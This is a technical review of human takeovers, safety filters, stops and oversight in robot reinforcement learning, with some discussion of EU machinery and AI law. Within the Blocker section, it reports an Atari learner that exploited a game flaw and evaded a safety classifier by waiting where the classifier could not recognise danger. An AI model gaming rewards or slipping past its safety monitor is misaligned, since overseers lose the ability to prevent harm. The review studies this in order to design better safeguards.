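Methods that rely on takeovers for safety assume that the trainer will act before anything goes wrong. That assumption is doubtful if people mostly react to stalled progress. For example, a cleaning robot driving toward dirt right behind a vase makes progress until it hits the vase, so the trainer may not take over in time.

Participants in the Q-OIL study watched a simulation in which nothing could break. They might have stepped in sooner if a real vase had been in the way. But the study scored corrections only by progress towards the goal, so pulling the robot's arm back from a vase would have counted as a bad correction.

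Still, other studies suggest that people wait to intervene. In Wang and colleagues' study, people corrected an unreliable robot arm only near the end of its path. In *ROVE* (2026), which trained a humanoid robot, people typically took over when the robot was already close to failing.

### Jumps at the handover

Taking control can itself make the robot move suddenly. A SpaceMouse moves the robot relative to its current position, so taking over with one causes no jump. But a system that copies the operator's hand may send the robot a pose to adopt. Suppose a robot's fingers are bent at 60 degrees around a cup while the operator's are almost straight, at 10 degrees. When the operator takes over, the robot's fingers immediately start to open by 50 degrees, and the cup falls.

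In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call these movements "gesture jumps". Their system blends the operator's corrections with what the policy is already doing. In the example, if the operator closes their fingers by 5 degrees, the robot could go from 60 to 65 degrees and keep hold of the cup. Over three long tasks, policies trained on data from this system did 19% better on average than policies trained on data from standard remote control.

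*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a different solution, in which the operator lines up their pose with the robot's before taking over, and the software then shifts the hand command from the policy's to the operator's over two seconds. At a constant rate, the fingers in the example would open at 25 degrees per second. The gradual shift protects the cup from a jerk and keeps the jerk out of the training data. But two seconds is a long time if the operator needs the robot to let go of something immediately.

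Teegavarapu and colleagues avoided this trade-off mechanically, by giving their two-armed robot a second pair of arms for the operator to hold. These arms moved with the robot's own while the policy was in control, so they were already in the right position when the operator grabbed them.

Taking over a humanoid is harder because the trainer's whole body has to match the robot's pose. In the *ROVE* system, a supervisor pauses the policy when they see trouble. A second person, wearing a motion-capture suit and headset, copies the robot's pose as closely as possible, and the supervisor then switches control to them. A filter smooths out any remaining difference. This works for a humanoid standing at a whiteboard, but not for one that is falling, because it can't pause long enough for someone to match its pose.

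Even skilled operators hesitated when they first took over, pulling the robot's hand back or taking time to get used to its position. HG-DAgger copied this hesitation too, and its policy did worse than the robot's original one. The *ROVE* program separates the hesitation from the recovery that follows. It adds a large penalty where the hesitation ends, so that the robot doesn't learn to favor the mistake or the hesitation because a successful recovery came after them. In one comparison on the whiteboard task, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success from 65% to 50%.

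After three rounds of takeovers and retraining, the humanoid's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. The method also did better on average than a version of Physical Intelligence's RECAP that used the same robot data and treated everything after the hesitant period as good.

### Faster learning or less damage?

These experiments give fairly good evidence that takeovers help robots learn. HG-DAgger and RLIF both beat policies trained only on demonstrations, and the newer methods learned more from each takeover. None of the experiments measured whether takeovers also prevented damage, which a training curve can't show.

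The studies measured success, training time and how much of the time the trainer was in control. Kelly and colleagues also counted collisions, but only with simulated cars and only after training, when nobody was taking over to correct the policy. No study compared damage during training with and without takeovers, or reported how often a trainer stepped in too late.

A falling intervention rate may mean either that the robot is making fewer mistakes or that the trainer has stopped noticing them.

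The two aims can also conflict, since the safest response to a dangerous movement may teach the robot less about its job. Mo and colleagues normally had the trainer steer the arm back towards a good path. In one test on the sandbag task, the trainer only moved it away from unsafe areas, as someone worried about damage would. The success rate afterwards fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL, and from 66% to 30% with a competing method that relies more on copying.

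To measure how much harm takeovers prevent, researchers could train the same robot with and without them, using cheap, replaceable objects. They would count the breakages and record how long each dangerous movement lasted before the trainer had control. Until someone does this, research on reaction times is the best guide to how much a trainer can prevent. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that HG-DAgger isn't suitable where a person can't quickly recognize and react to an unsafe situation. Luo and colleagues leave the safety of learning on a live robot to future work.

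Researchers use other safeguards alongside takeovers. Liu, Mai and colleagues also let the operator end an attempt immediately if the robot reached a dangerous state that steering couldn't fix. In their tests with a single real arm, Teegavarapu and colleagues confined every commanded movement to a fixed box, whether the command came from the policy or the person.

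## What limits the damage when the trainer is too late?

A late takeover does less harm if the robot is moving slowly and can't push hard. Software can also reject some of the policy's proposed actions before the robot moves. The most dependable limits are in the motors, the brakes and a separate safety controller, because they work no matter what the policy has learned.

### Reduced speed and the enabling switch

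A slower robot travels less far before it stops, and it hits less hard. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so at 0.25 metres per second an arm has a sixteenth of the energy it would have at 1 metre per second.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, includes a limit called *reduced speed*. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, the 2025 edition sets this limit at 250 millimetres per second. Helander and Karwan called the same figure arbitrary in 1987.

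Someone who teaches an industrial robot from within its reach usually holds a three-position *enabling switch*. The robot can move only while the person holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go stops the robot, as with a dead-man switch. Squeezing hard also stops it, because a startled person may clench their hand instead of opening it. After a clench, the person has to let go completely before the switch will work again, so that the robot doesn't start moving as soon as the hand relaxes.

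The robot runs only while the trainer holds the switch, so a trainer who drops it or walks away stops the robot without having to decide anything. But a trainer can hold the switch while looking out of the window, so holding it doesn't prove that they are paying attention. The switch also doesn't remove the trainer's reaction time, which averaged about half a second in Sugimoto's experiment.

### Emergency stops

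The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a law on machine safety, requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous movement as quickly as possible without creating new risks. The machine must then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the device, and the reset may only permit a restart, not cause one. The regulation separately requires that nothing the machine is holding may fall, even if the power fails. A gripper that opens when it loses power would therefore be a poor choice for a robot that carries vases.

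Under the Regulation, the emergency stop is a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. ISO 10218 seems consistent with this. By default, it requires less reliability from the emergency stop than from a *protective stop*, which happens automatically when, for example, someone breaks a light beam. IBF Solutions' table lists performance level c for the emergency stop, on a scale from a to e, and level d for the protective stop, the enabling switch and the reduced-speed limit.

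*The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two safety specialists at the automation company KEBA, describes the options for meeting the higher requirement in a draft of the standard. One was to show fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours, or about one in 257 years of continuous operation.

Simple wiring helps limit the damage. Standard Bots' arm connects each external safety device, such as an extra stop button, through a pair of inputs. If either input loses its 24 volts, the controller treats both as off, so one stray signal can't keep the robot running.

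### Force limits and compliant control

An ordinary position controller pushes harder and harder until the arm reaches the commanded position, even if a hand is in the way. *Compliant control* makes the arm behave more like a spring:

force = stiffness × (commanded position − actual position)

If the policy commands a position 5 centimetres below the surface of a table, an arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre presses on the table with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Raising the stiffness to 2,000 newtons per metre increases the force to 100 newtons. A policy that is still learning might command a position a metre below the table, so the designer also needs to cap the force.

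The spring formula describes steady pressing. On impact, the moving arm's momentum adds to the force, which is another reason to limit the arm's speed.

Standard Bots' arm also stops when it detects a collision. It estimates the torque at each joint from the motor current and checks for discrepancies, and it has an accelerometer in each joint. It needs the mass value for whatever it carries, because an unexpected weight can look like a push. This requirement is awkward for a robot learning to pick up unfamiliar objects.

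These measures protect people better than they protect vases. A push of 1.6 newtons at the rim will tip over a vase that weighs 1 kilogram, stands 30 centimetres tall and has a base 10 centimetres wide. A person would hardly notice a push that light. A robot that stops when it detects a collision has already hit the vase.

### Speed-and-separation monitoring

In *speed-and-separation monitoring*, sensors track the people near the robot, and the controller stops it while there is still enough room to brake. This requires no button press or collision.

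Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, tried out a draft of the rule at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The robot has to stop when its distance from a person falls below

S = v_H × (T_R + T_B) + v_R × T_R + B + C

v_H and v_R are the speeds of the human and the robot. T_R is the time the system takes to detect the person and issue a stop, T_B is the braking time, and B is the braking distance. C is a margin for the sizes of the person and robot and for errors in measuring their positions. The formula assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot the whole time and the robot keeps its full speed until it starts to brake.

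Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, the system takes 0.3 seconds to react, the robot slows by 2 metres per second every second, and the margin is 0.2 metres. Braking takes 0.5 seconds and covers 0.25 metres. The testbed's default walking speed is 2 metres per second, so

S = 2 × (0.3 + 0.5) + 1 × 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 2.35 metres

About two thirds of that is the person's own walking. The draft also allowed the system to use the person's measured speed instead of the default, which makes a large difference if the person is standing still:

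| Robot speed | Default walking speed | Person standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2.35 m | 0.75 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 1.14 m | 0.29 m |

If the safety system assumes the default speed for the trainer's movement, a trainer standing a metre away will trigger a stop even when the robot is moving slowly. If it uses the trainer's measured speed, they can stand much closer, but the robot may not have room to stop if they suddenly lean in. Robots that stop slowly need far more space. For the industrial humanoid that took up to 1.1 seconds to stop after a light curtain detected someone, the person's walking alone would add 2.2 metres to the required distance.

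The system must also detect everyone. The testbed used two laser scanners about 40 centimetres above the floor and looked for changes from a recorded background. One person could hide another from the scanners. If someone moved a piece of equipment after the recording, a person could also walk in undetected through the space where it had stood. The system would not protect a vase that was there during the recording, because the vase would be part of the background. Szabo and colleagues note that the system had not been through safety qualification.

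### Fixed limits in software

A *workspace limit* can protect the vase. The controller compares each command with a permitted region, such as the fixed box that Teegavarapu and colleagues used. If the policy commands a position of 62 centimetres and the box ends at 50, the controller sends the gripper to 50 instead.

If the controller reacts only when the robot reaches the edge of the box, the box has to end well short of the danger. With a stopping time of 0.6 seconds, a robot could travel up to 15 centimetres past the edge at 0.25 metres per second and 45 centimetres at 0.75. The designer also has to know where the danger is. A box that keeps the gripper away from a vase may not keep the robot's elbow away, and it may no longer protect the vase if someone moves it.

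A *safety filter* predicts what a proposed action would lead to, and replaces the action if the robot might not be able to avoid an accident afterwards. For the cleaning robot, a simple filter could allow a speed *v* only if

v × t + v² / (2A) < distance to the vase

where *t* is the reaction time and *A* is how quickly the robot can slow down. Suppose *t* is 0.1 seconds, *A* is 1 metre per second squared and the vase is 10 centimetres away. At 0.5 metres per second the robot would need 17.5 centimetres to stop, so the filter blocks the action. At 0.3 it would need 7.5 centimetres, so the filter allows it.

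The filter works only if its numbers are right. On a polished floor where the brakes are half as effective, the robot would need 12 centimetres to stop from 0.3 metres per second, and the filter would have approved a movement that ended in a collision. Some filters have mathematical proofs of safety, but those proofs also depend on knowing how the robot moves.

### Recovery RL: a second policy for emergencies

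Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, have the robot learn what is dangerous from examples. One policy tries to do the task. When it proposes an action that looks too risky, a second policy takes over and tries to get the robot back to safety. The program estimates risk as

risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × (average risk at the next step)

where *c* is 1 if the robot is already in a forbidden state, such as touching the vase, and 0 otherwise. The constant γ makes distant dangers count for less.

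Suppose γ is 0.8 and the limit on risk is 0.3. If the robot will certainly hit the vase in five steps, the risk is 0.8⁵ = 0.33 and the recovery policy takes over. At six steps, the risk is 0.26 and the task policy stays in control. With γ at 0.95, the recovery policy would take over 23 steps ahead. But if γ is too high, the estimated risk spreads so widely that the program has trouble distinguishing safe situations from dangerous ones.

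The program needs examples of accidents before it starts, so for the cleaning robot, somebody would have to knock over some vases on purpose. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues put the robot in various places and steered it at the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where an arm had to pull out one block without toppling others, they used 20,000 recorded steps, although 1,000 were enough for good results. The method did much worse without this preparation.

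In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. It achieved about three times as many on a real da Vinci surgical robot, which had to move its tool to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. This test had only three runs per method. Also, because the score is a ratio, a robot that succeeds often enough can score well despite many collisions.

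In most tasks, when the robot broke a rule, the recovery policy was usually already in control. The program had detected the danger but couldn't avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the program could call a person instead. But five steps of warning at the TurtleBot's 33 milliseconds per decision is less than 0.2 seconds, so the robot would need to be able to pause while it waited.

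### A classifier trained on vetoes

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to turn a person's vetoes into an automatic filter. They defined a catastrophe in each of three Atari games, such as letting the paddle get too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic action. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. The Blocker took over from the person, and the game went back to full speed.

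Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw it, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the player has to avoid a coyote, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. A robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds and failed at that lower rate per decision would still have an accident about every five and a half minutes.

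An earlier Road Runner Blocker did much worse. The game has a flaw that lets the player earn more points by dying at the right moment. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited for the coyote there, where the Blocker didn't recognize the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

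A Blocker needs examples of catastrophes, and the person has to wait for the learner to attempt them:

time = (seconds per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

For Pong, the person had to watch for 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. A learner that already avoided most catastrophes might attempt one only every 100,000 observations instead of every 166, and the person would have to watch for about 110 days. This is a serious problem for modern robots, which usually start from an already competent policy. The trainer could stage some dangerous situations, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did, but could easily leave out the one that matters.

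Saunders and colleagues also point out that a person can't do the initial blocking if the task is too fast. They were able to slow down Pong, but a trainer can't slow down a physical event such as a vase falling.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) applies a similar idea to learning on real robots. A learned agent, trained at the same time as the policy, decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control. A person can still take over, which probably matters most at the start, when the agent has had little chance to learn what is dangerous.

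### What does a blocked action teach the robot?

When a filter replaces an action, the program needs a rule for which action to learn from. For example, the cleaning robot is 35 centimetres from the vase, where turning left has a Q-value of 0.81. The policy proposes driving on, but the filter turns the robot left.

| What the program records | Value of driving on | Likely effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
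| The left turn | Unchanged | It may keep proposing to drive on |
| Driving on, with the result of the left turn | 0.81 | It has no reason to prefer the left turn |
| Driving on, with the same result and a penalty of 1 | −0.19 | It learns to propose the left turn |

Recovery RL records the action the policy proposed, even when the filter replaces it, together with the result of the replacement. When Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the replacement action instead, the robot hardly ever completed its task, because the policy never learned what its own proposals led to. But recording the proposed action can make the policy depend on the filter. If the filter steers the robot round the vase, the policy has no reason to avoid driving at it. A filter that backs the robot away would delay it, which would give the policy a mild reason to avoid being blocked.

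Saunders and colleagues add a penalty, which teaches the policy more directly, but the learner has to retain what it learned. After it had mastered Pong, it still attempted a catastrophe about once every 83 games. When the researchers turned off learning, the rate fell to about one in 333, and when they also turned off random exploration, it fell to zero. The main cause seems to have been *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network's new training overwrites something it learned earlier. Once the learner stopped attempting catastrophes, it got no new examples of them being penalized.

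Anyone who watched only the screen would have seen a perfect safety record. A robot with a good filter can look just as safe while its policy keeps outputting commands that would drive it into the vase. If a sensor then fails, or the owner removes the filter because it no longer seems necessary, the robot hits the vase.

The designer should record what the policy proposes as well as what the robot does. If the filter blocks 50 proposals in the first hour and two in the tenth, the policy is probably improving. Before loosening the filter, the designer could stop the learning and test the policy without the filter, using cheap objects and keeping people out of reach. Later retraining could bring the mistakes back, so the designer would need to repeat the test afterward.

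### ISO 10218 on teaching modes

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the third edition of ISO 10218-1, the part for robot manufacturers. Part 2 covers installing robots in a workplace. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the 2025 edition also includes the rules for robots that work alongside people, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

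The standard sets requirements for an automatic mode and two manual modes, one at reduced speed and one at high speed. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the mode selector should be lockable in each position, for example with a removable key or an access code. In the draft that KEBA's specialists described, certain robots also needed safety-rated speed monitoring in the reduced-speed mode, so the limit wouldn't depend on the ordinary control program.

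These modes don't fit live training well. In ordinary manual teaching, a person commands the movements, but a robot learning from approval or takeovers chooses its own, even though its trainer may be standing next to it. That seems closer to automatic operation, so the designer would need separation monitoring or force limits to protect the trainer, not just an enabling switch.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

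ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but the Machinery Regulation is binding. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It has specific requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour":

- The control system must not let the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
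- Changes to settings or rules must not create hazards, including changes the machine makes while it is learning.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.

The Regulation also requires designers to avoid work that involves long periods of concentrated monitoring, such as the monitoring in many of the takeover experiments. It doesn't require a person to approve each action.

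According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. A Blocker that kept learning on the job would probably need this assessment if the robot relied on it for safety, while a fixed workspace box would not. This gives manufacturers a reason to let the policy learn but keep the safety functions fixed.

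The law doesn't give a technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour", as Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out, so it is unclear whether the term covers a policy that stops learning before the robot is sold. The law also exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, and many household appliances that other EU product laws cover. The cleaning robot may be one of these appliances.

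### The EU AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The person in charge must be able to monitor the system, override its decisions and stop it safely. The designer must also help that person stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

Since July 2026, Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery that would have counted as high-risk only because of the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends both laws, made this change by moving machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). EUROGIP, a French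 occupational safety organization, explains that the move excludes machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations, so that manufacturers don't have to follow two overlapping sets of rules.

A robot can still be subject to Article 14 if its software does something that the AI Act lists as high-risk in its own right. A robot tutor that assesses what pupils have learned might qualify. The Omnibus also postponed these obligations. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*National Law Review*, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

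## How well do people keep watch, and when can they stop?

A veto window or a stop button does nothing while the trainer is looking away. At home, trainers will often be cooking or minding children while the robot learns, and Beauchamp found that when people's other task was harder, a robot travelled further before they stopped it. Designers therefore need to know how much of the time people watch, and what evidence would justify letting them stop watching.

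### How much do trainers watch?

People who have something else to do miss many of a robot's actions. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) asked 12 people to teach a robot to sort coloured cups while also copying out lists of words at a desk that faced away from it. When people could watch whenever they liked, they gave feedback on an average of 5.8 of the robot's 12 actions. Passers-by give feedback even less often. In *SAIL*, Short, Allevato and Thomaz put a robot in a public atrium, where it practised placing a block in a bowl and tipping it out again. Over six sessions of up to an hour each, people labelled 163 of its 496 actions, about a third.

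These people were free to look away, so the figures show how they divided their time. It is harder to find out how often a trainer who is supposed to be watching misses something. Research on other kinds of monitoring, beginning with wartime radar operators, found that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. A robot trainer's attention probably declines too, but experiments on robot teaching tend to be short. In the cup study, for example, each person's session fitted into an hour. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue and inconsistent response times among its reasons for automating supervision, but measures neither.

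Frequent questions also have drawbacks. Faulkner and colleagues cite research on other kinds of work showing that frequent interruptions make people worse at complex tasks. The teacher in Plymouth, whose workload stayed level over 25 sessions, got into the habit of refusing good suggestions.

A trainer may also relax because the robot seems to have learned more than it has. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026), a non-systematic review of 20 studies, found that people judge whether a robot is learning from cues such as its gaze and responsiveness. In some of the studies the robot learned nothing, yet people adjusted their demonstrations as if it were learning. The review doesn't show that anyone stopped watching as a result, but it is a reason for caution about robots that use gaze to announce their actions, as Sophie did.

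### Attention-modified policy shaping

*Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) proposes attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS), a method for trainers who are not always watching. The robot explores more while the trainer is watching and less while they are away.

It builds on *policy shaping*, which keeps the trainer's feedback separate from the task's rewards. For each action in each situation, the program counts the "good" presses, subtracts the "bad" ones and calls the difference Δ. The probability that the action is a good one, judging only by the feedback, is

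P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where C is how often the program assumes the trainer is right. With C at 0.9, one "good" gives 90%, two give 99%, and one "bad" gives 10%. An action with no feedback gets 50%. The program multiplies this by the probability it would give the action from the task's rewards alone, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that, based on rewards alone, a cleaning robot would go left round the vase 30% of the time and straight on 70% of the time. The trainer has pressed "good" once for going left and "bad" once for going straight on. Multiplying each probability by its weight from the feedback gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for left and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for straight on, so the robot now goes left 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79% of the time.

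AMPS then narrows the choice according to whether the trainer is there:

| Trainer | Actions the robot chooses from |
|---|---|
| Watching | Half the time, actions the trainer hasn't seen in this situation; half the time, approved ones |
| Away | Approved actions only |

If no action qualifies, the robot uses ordinary policy shaping. This leaves a gap in the protection, because a robot that meets a new situation while the trainer is away has no approved action and may try anything.

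Having a trainer present doesn't make the exploration safe, because feedback comes after the action. AMPS also makes the robot least predictable when someone is likely to be standing beside it. In a home, the robot would also need a veto window or a stop button.

### Asking the trainer to come back

In the active version, the robot asks for the trainer's attention if no action in the current situation has more "good" than "bad" presses, and if enough actions have passed since the last request to give the trainer a break. The robot then waits until the trainer arrives.

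Faulkner and colleagues first tested this in simulation, replacing the person with a program that always gave correct feedback. Over 100 rounds of the cup task, the robot needed feedback on 19 actions on average, compared with 185 when it asked at regular intervals, and it earned 11% more reward.

The 12 people who taught the real robot used three versions, each for 12 actions:

| | Trainer decides when to watch (AMPS) | Robot asks at regular intervals | Robot asks when unsure (active AMPS) |
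|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that got feedback | 5.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Words copied | 77 | 120 | 136 |

People copied 77.5% more words with the active version than when they chose when to watch, but only 13% more than with regular requests, so most of the benefit came from telling people when to come rather than from picking the right moments. The study found no difference in how well the robot learned, though 12 actions are too few to show one. Ratings of how annoying the robot was didn't differ significantly.

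The robot judged whether participants were attentive by using an overhead camera to look for the red jacket each one wore, so someone standing at the table reading their phone would have counted as attentive. When the robot failed to grasp a cup, a researcher put the cup where it should have gone and told the participant to judge the action as if it had worked. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about people's time but almost none about accidents.

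The rule for asking also has two weaknesses that would matter in a home. First, if the robot meets an unfamiliar situation during the trainer's break, it acts without asking. Second, it stops asking about a situation after a single "good". In a practice run, the robot stopped asking altogether after 73 actions. If one of the trainer's "good" presses had been a mistake, the robot would have kept repeating the bad action until the trainer happened to notice and object.

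### One person, several robots

Robots that ask for help make it possible for one person to look after several, as the ThriftyDAgger study with three simulated robots showed. But two robots may need help at once. Suppose each robot needs one minute of help every half hour. If the robots' problems are unrelated, the chance that the person is already busy when a robot asks is about

1 − (29/30)^(number of other robots)

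This is 3% with two robots, 26% with 10 and 47% with 20, before counting the extra delay as requests pile up. The true figures could be higher, because robots that share a policy tend to make the same mistakes. A bad update, or a change in the lighting in one warehouse, could make all of them ask in the same minute.

*Fleet-DAgger* (2022), from the AUTOLab at Berkeley, gives every robot a priority score and assigns the available people to the robots with the highest scores. How well this prevents losses depends on what goes into the score. Suppose one robot is stuck at a drawer, where waiting does no harm, and another is holding a tray, where each second of waiting adds an expected loss of 0.6. If each needs 20 seconds of help, helping the robot at the drawer first adds an expected loss of 12, while helping the one with the tray first adds none, regardless of which robot asked first.

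Even the best ranking leaves some robots waiting, so each one needs a safe holding action, such as putting its tray down.

### Supervising over a network

People who supervise several robots often do so remotely. Three of the 12 people in the cup study suggested easier ways to combine teaching with their other work, including giving feedback remotely. But a remote trainer sees the robot late, and the trainer's command takes time to reach it. Both delays add to the overrun. For an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second, with an average trainer and an ordinary emergency stop, the overrun was up to 28 centimetres. If the video and the command each take 0.2 seconds to arrive, it rises to 38 centimetres. If the connection also freezes for two seconds, it rises to 88 centimetres, so the danger can't be judged from the average delay alone. A remote arm should stop by itself if it receives no signal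 from the trainer's computer for a fraction of a second, provided stopping is safe.

Network delay also shortens the time a trainer has to veto an action. With the same delays, a two-second window leaves 1.6 seconds. The delay also disrupts learning, because TAMER and COACH would credit the wrong actions. The program could avoid this error by recording which video frame was on the trainer's screen when they pressed the button.

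### What a falling takeover rate can mean

Researchers often treat fewer takeovers as a sign that a robot needs less supervision. But the number of takeovers depends on three things:

takeovers = difficult situations × share the policy gets wrong × share of those mistakes the trainer catches

Suppose a robot at first faces 100 difficult situations an hour and gets 20% of them wrong, and its trainer catches 90% of the mistakes. The trainer then takes over 18 times an hour. A week later, the rate is 4.5. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways this could have happened.

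| | Difficult situations | Policy wrong | Trainer catches | Takeovers | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20% | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| Better policy | 100 | 5% | 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Inattentive trainer | 100 | 20% | 22.5% | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| Easier situations | 25 | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The takeover log looks the same in all three cases. If the trainer has become inattentive, however, the robot makes nearly eight times as many uncorrected mistakes as before. If the situations have become easier, the danger returns as soon as difficult ones do, for example when the owner buys another vase.

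A designer can check each factor separately. Running the policy on the same test situations every week shows whether it has improved. Staging mistakes with harmless objects shows how many the trainer catches. If the trainer catches only 6 out of 20, then 4.5 takeovers an hour probably mean the robot is making about 15 mistakes an hour.

### UniIntervene: software that takes over first

The takeover rate can also fall because software has started to do the trainer's job. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) argues that supervising a learning robot takes effort mainly because the robot explores unproductively, and less because it fails catastrophically. Its software detects stalled progress and intervenes so that the person doesn't have to.

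A neural network estimates a value V, which runs from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at the end. The software then compares recent progress with an expected gain of ε per step:

risk = (1 − V) × [(ε − latest gain) + γ × (ε − gain before that) + …]

where γ makes older steps count for less. Suppose V is 0.3, ε is 0.05, γ is 0.9 and the robot's last three gains were 0.01, 0 and −0.01. The risk is 0.7 × (0.06 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.04) = 0.10. A robot that gained 0.05 at each step would score 0. When the risk is high enough, the software looks through a memory of earlier interventions for a similar situation, picks a better state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers towards it.

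"Risk" here means the risk of wasting time. In the earlier HIL-SERL example, the value rose from 0.66 to 0.73 as the cleaning robot drove at the vase. This gain of 0.07 exceeds the expected 0.05, so the software would let the robot continue.

The October successor, *UniIntervene++*, chooses among three controllers: the policy, a routine that steers the robot back to the path of a successful demonstration, and a task-specific program that combines ready-made movements. The table gives the results from both papers, averaged over five real tasks with one arm. Only some of the tasks were the same in both papers.

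| Method | June: success / steps under human control | October: success / steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% / 34.3% | 83.7% / 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 88% / 14.6% | 83.7% / 18.8% |
| AutoSERL | | 73.7% / 14.3% |
| UniIntervene++ | | 89.7% / 0.8% |

In June, UniIntervene reduced human control by 57% and raised success by a relative 8.6%, or seven percentage points. With 100 test attempts per method, the rise in success could be due to chance, and in October the two methods tied. The reduction in human control is more convincing because it appeared in all five tasks.

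Comparing intervention rates between papers is risky, though. The June and October papers both tested whiteboard wiping with the same model of robot arm. HIL-SERL reached 85% success in both, but a person controlled 30.5% of the steps in June's paper and 63.1% in October's. UniIntervene's rate on that task was 10.9% in both, so the October paper may have reused the earlier runs. If so, a change in how readily the operators stepped in could explain part of the gap between HIL-SERL and UniIntervene.

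### A backstop who rarely has anything to do

With UniIntervene++, a person controlled only 0.8% of the steps, but some form of assistance, nearly all of it automatic, was in control for 56% of training. The task-specific program seems to have been essential. Without it, and with no human corrections, the robot never learned either of the two tasks on which *UniIntervene++* tested this.

Most human takeovers came early in training, but the person has to keep watching to be able to step in. The longest task, moving a ring, took 131 minutes of training, and a person controlled 0.3% of the steps, or roughly 24 seconds. That is far less work than steering the robot half the time, but it may be harder to do well. In the 1987 reaction-time model, even an ideal observer becomes slower to press stop as danger becomes rarer, and a bored person may not be looking at the robot.

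The system also tests whether the policy still needs help by occasionally withholding the software's own assistance for a short stretch. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. After several passes in a row, the unassisted stretches get longer, and after a safety failure they get shorter. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91% as its success rate, measured separately, rose from 0 to 88%. This is better evidence than a falling takeover rate because it comes from watching the policy work without help.

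### AutoSERL: no human at the controls

Liu and colleagues go further by replacing the person's interventions with rules based on a single demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the arm's position with a section of the demonstrated path that moves forward during the attempt. If the arm is more than 2 centimetres from that section and the nearest point on it lies ahead, AutoSERL moves the arm to that point. If the arm has been stuck near the target for 20 steps, AutoSERL moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

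AutoSERL learned six tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector and pulling open a drawer, in 8 to 45 minutes each. The robot then succeeded in all 50 test attempts at each task. HIL-SERL, which used 20 demonstrations and a person who intervened, took longer on three tasks, the same time on two and slightly less on one.

The software stops helping for good once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than 10 interventions, as long as every attempt starts from the same position. On the drawer task, leaving the help on made the final policy worse, so withdrawing it can improve learning. But one success is weak evidence of competence, because a policy that passes half the time would need only two attempts on average to pass. That is acceptable with a plug and a socket, where a later failure means only one more attempt.

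AutoSERL still needs a person to label each attempt as a success or a failure. In *UniIntervene++*'s comparison, people also had to control the robot 14% of the time, because AutoSERL's rules didn't cover every kind of failure. In one attempt, the gripper closed without catching the ring, but the software returned the arm to the demonstrated path and it continued to the target without the ring.

### Which harms could these tests have revealed?

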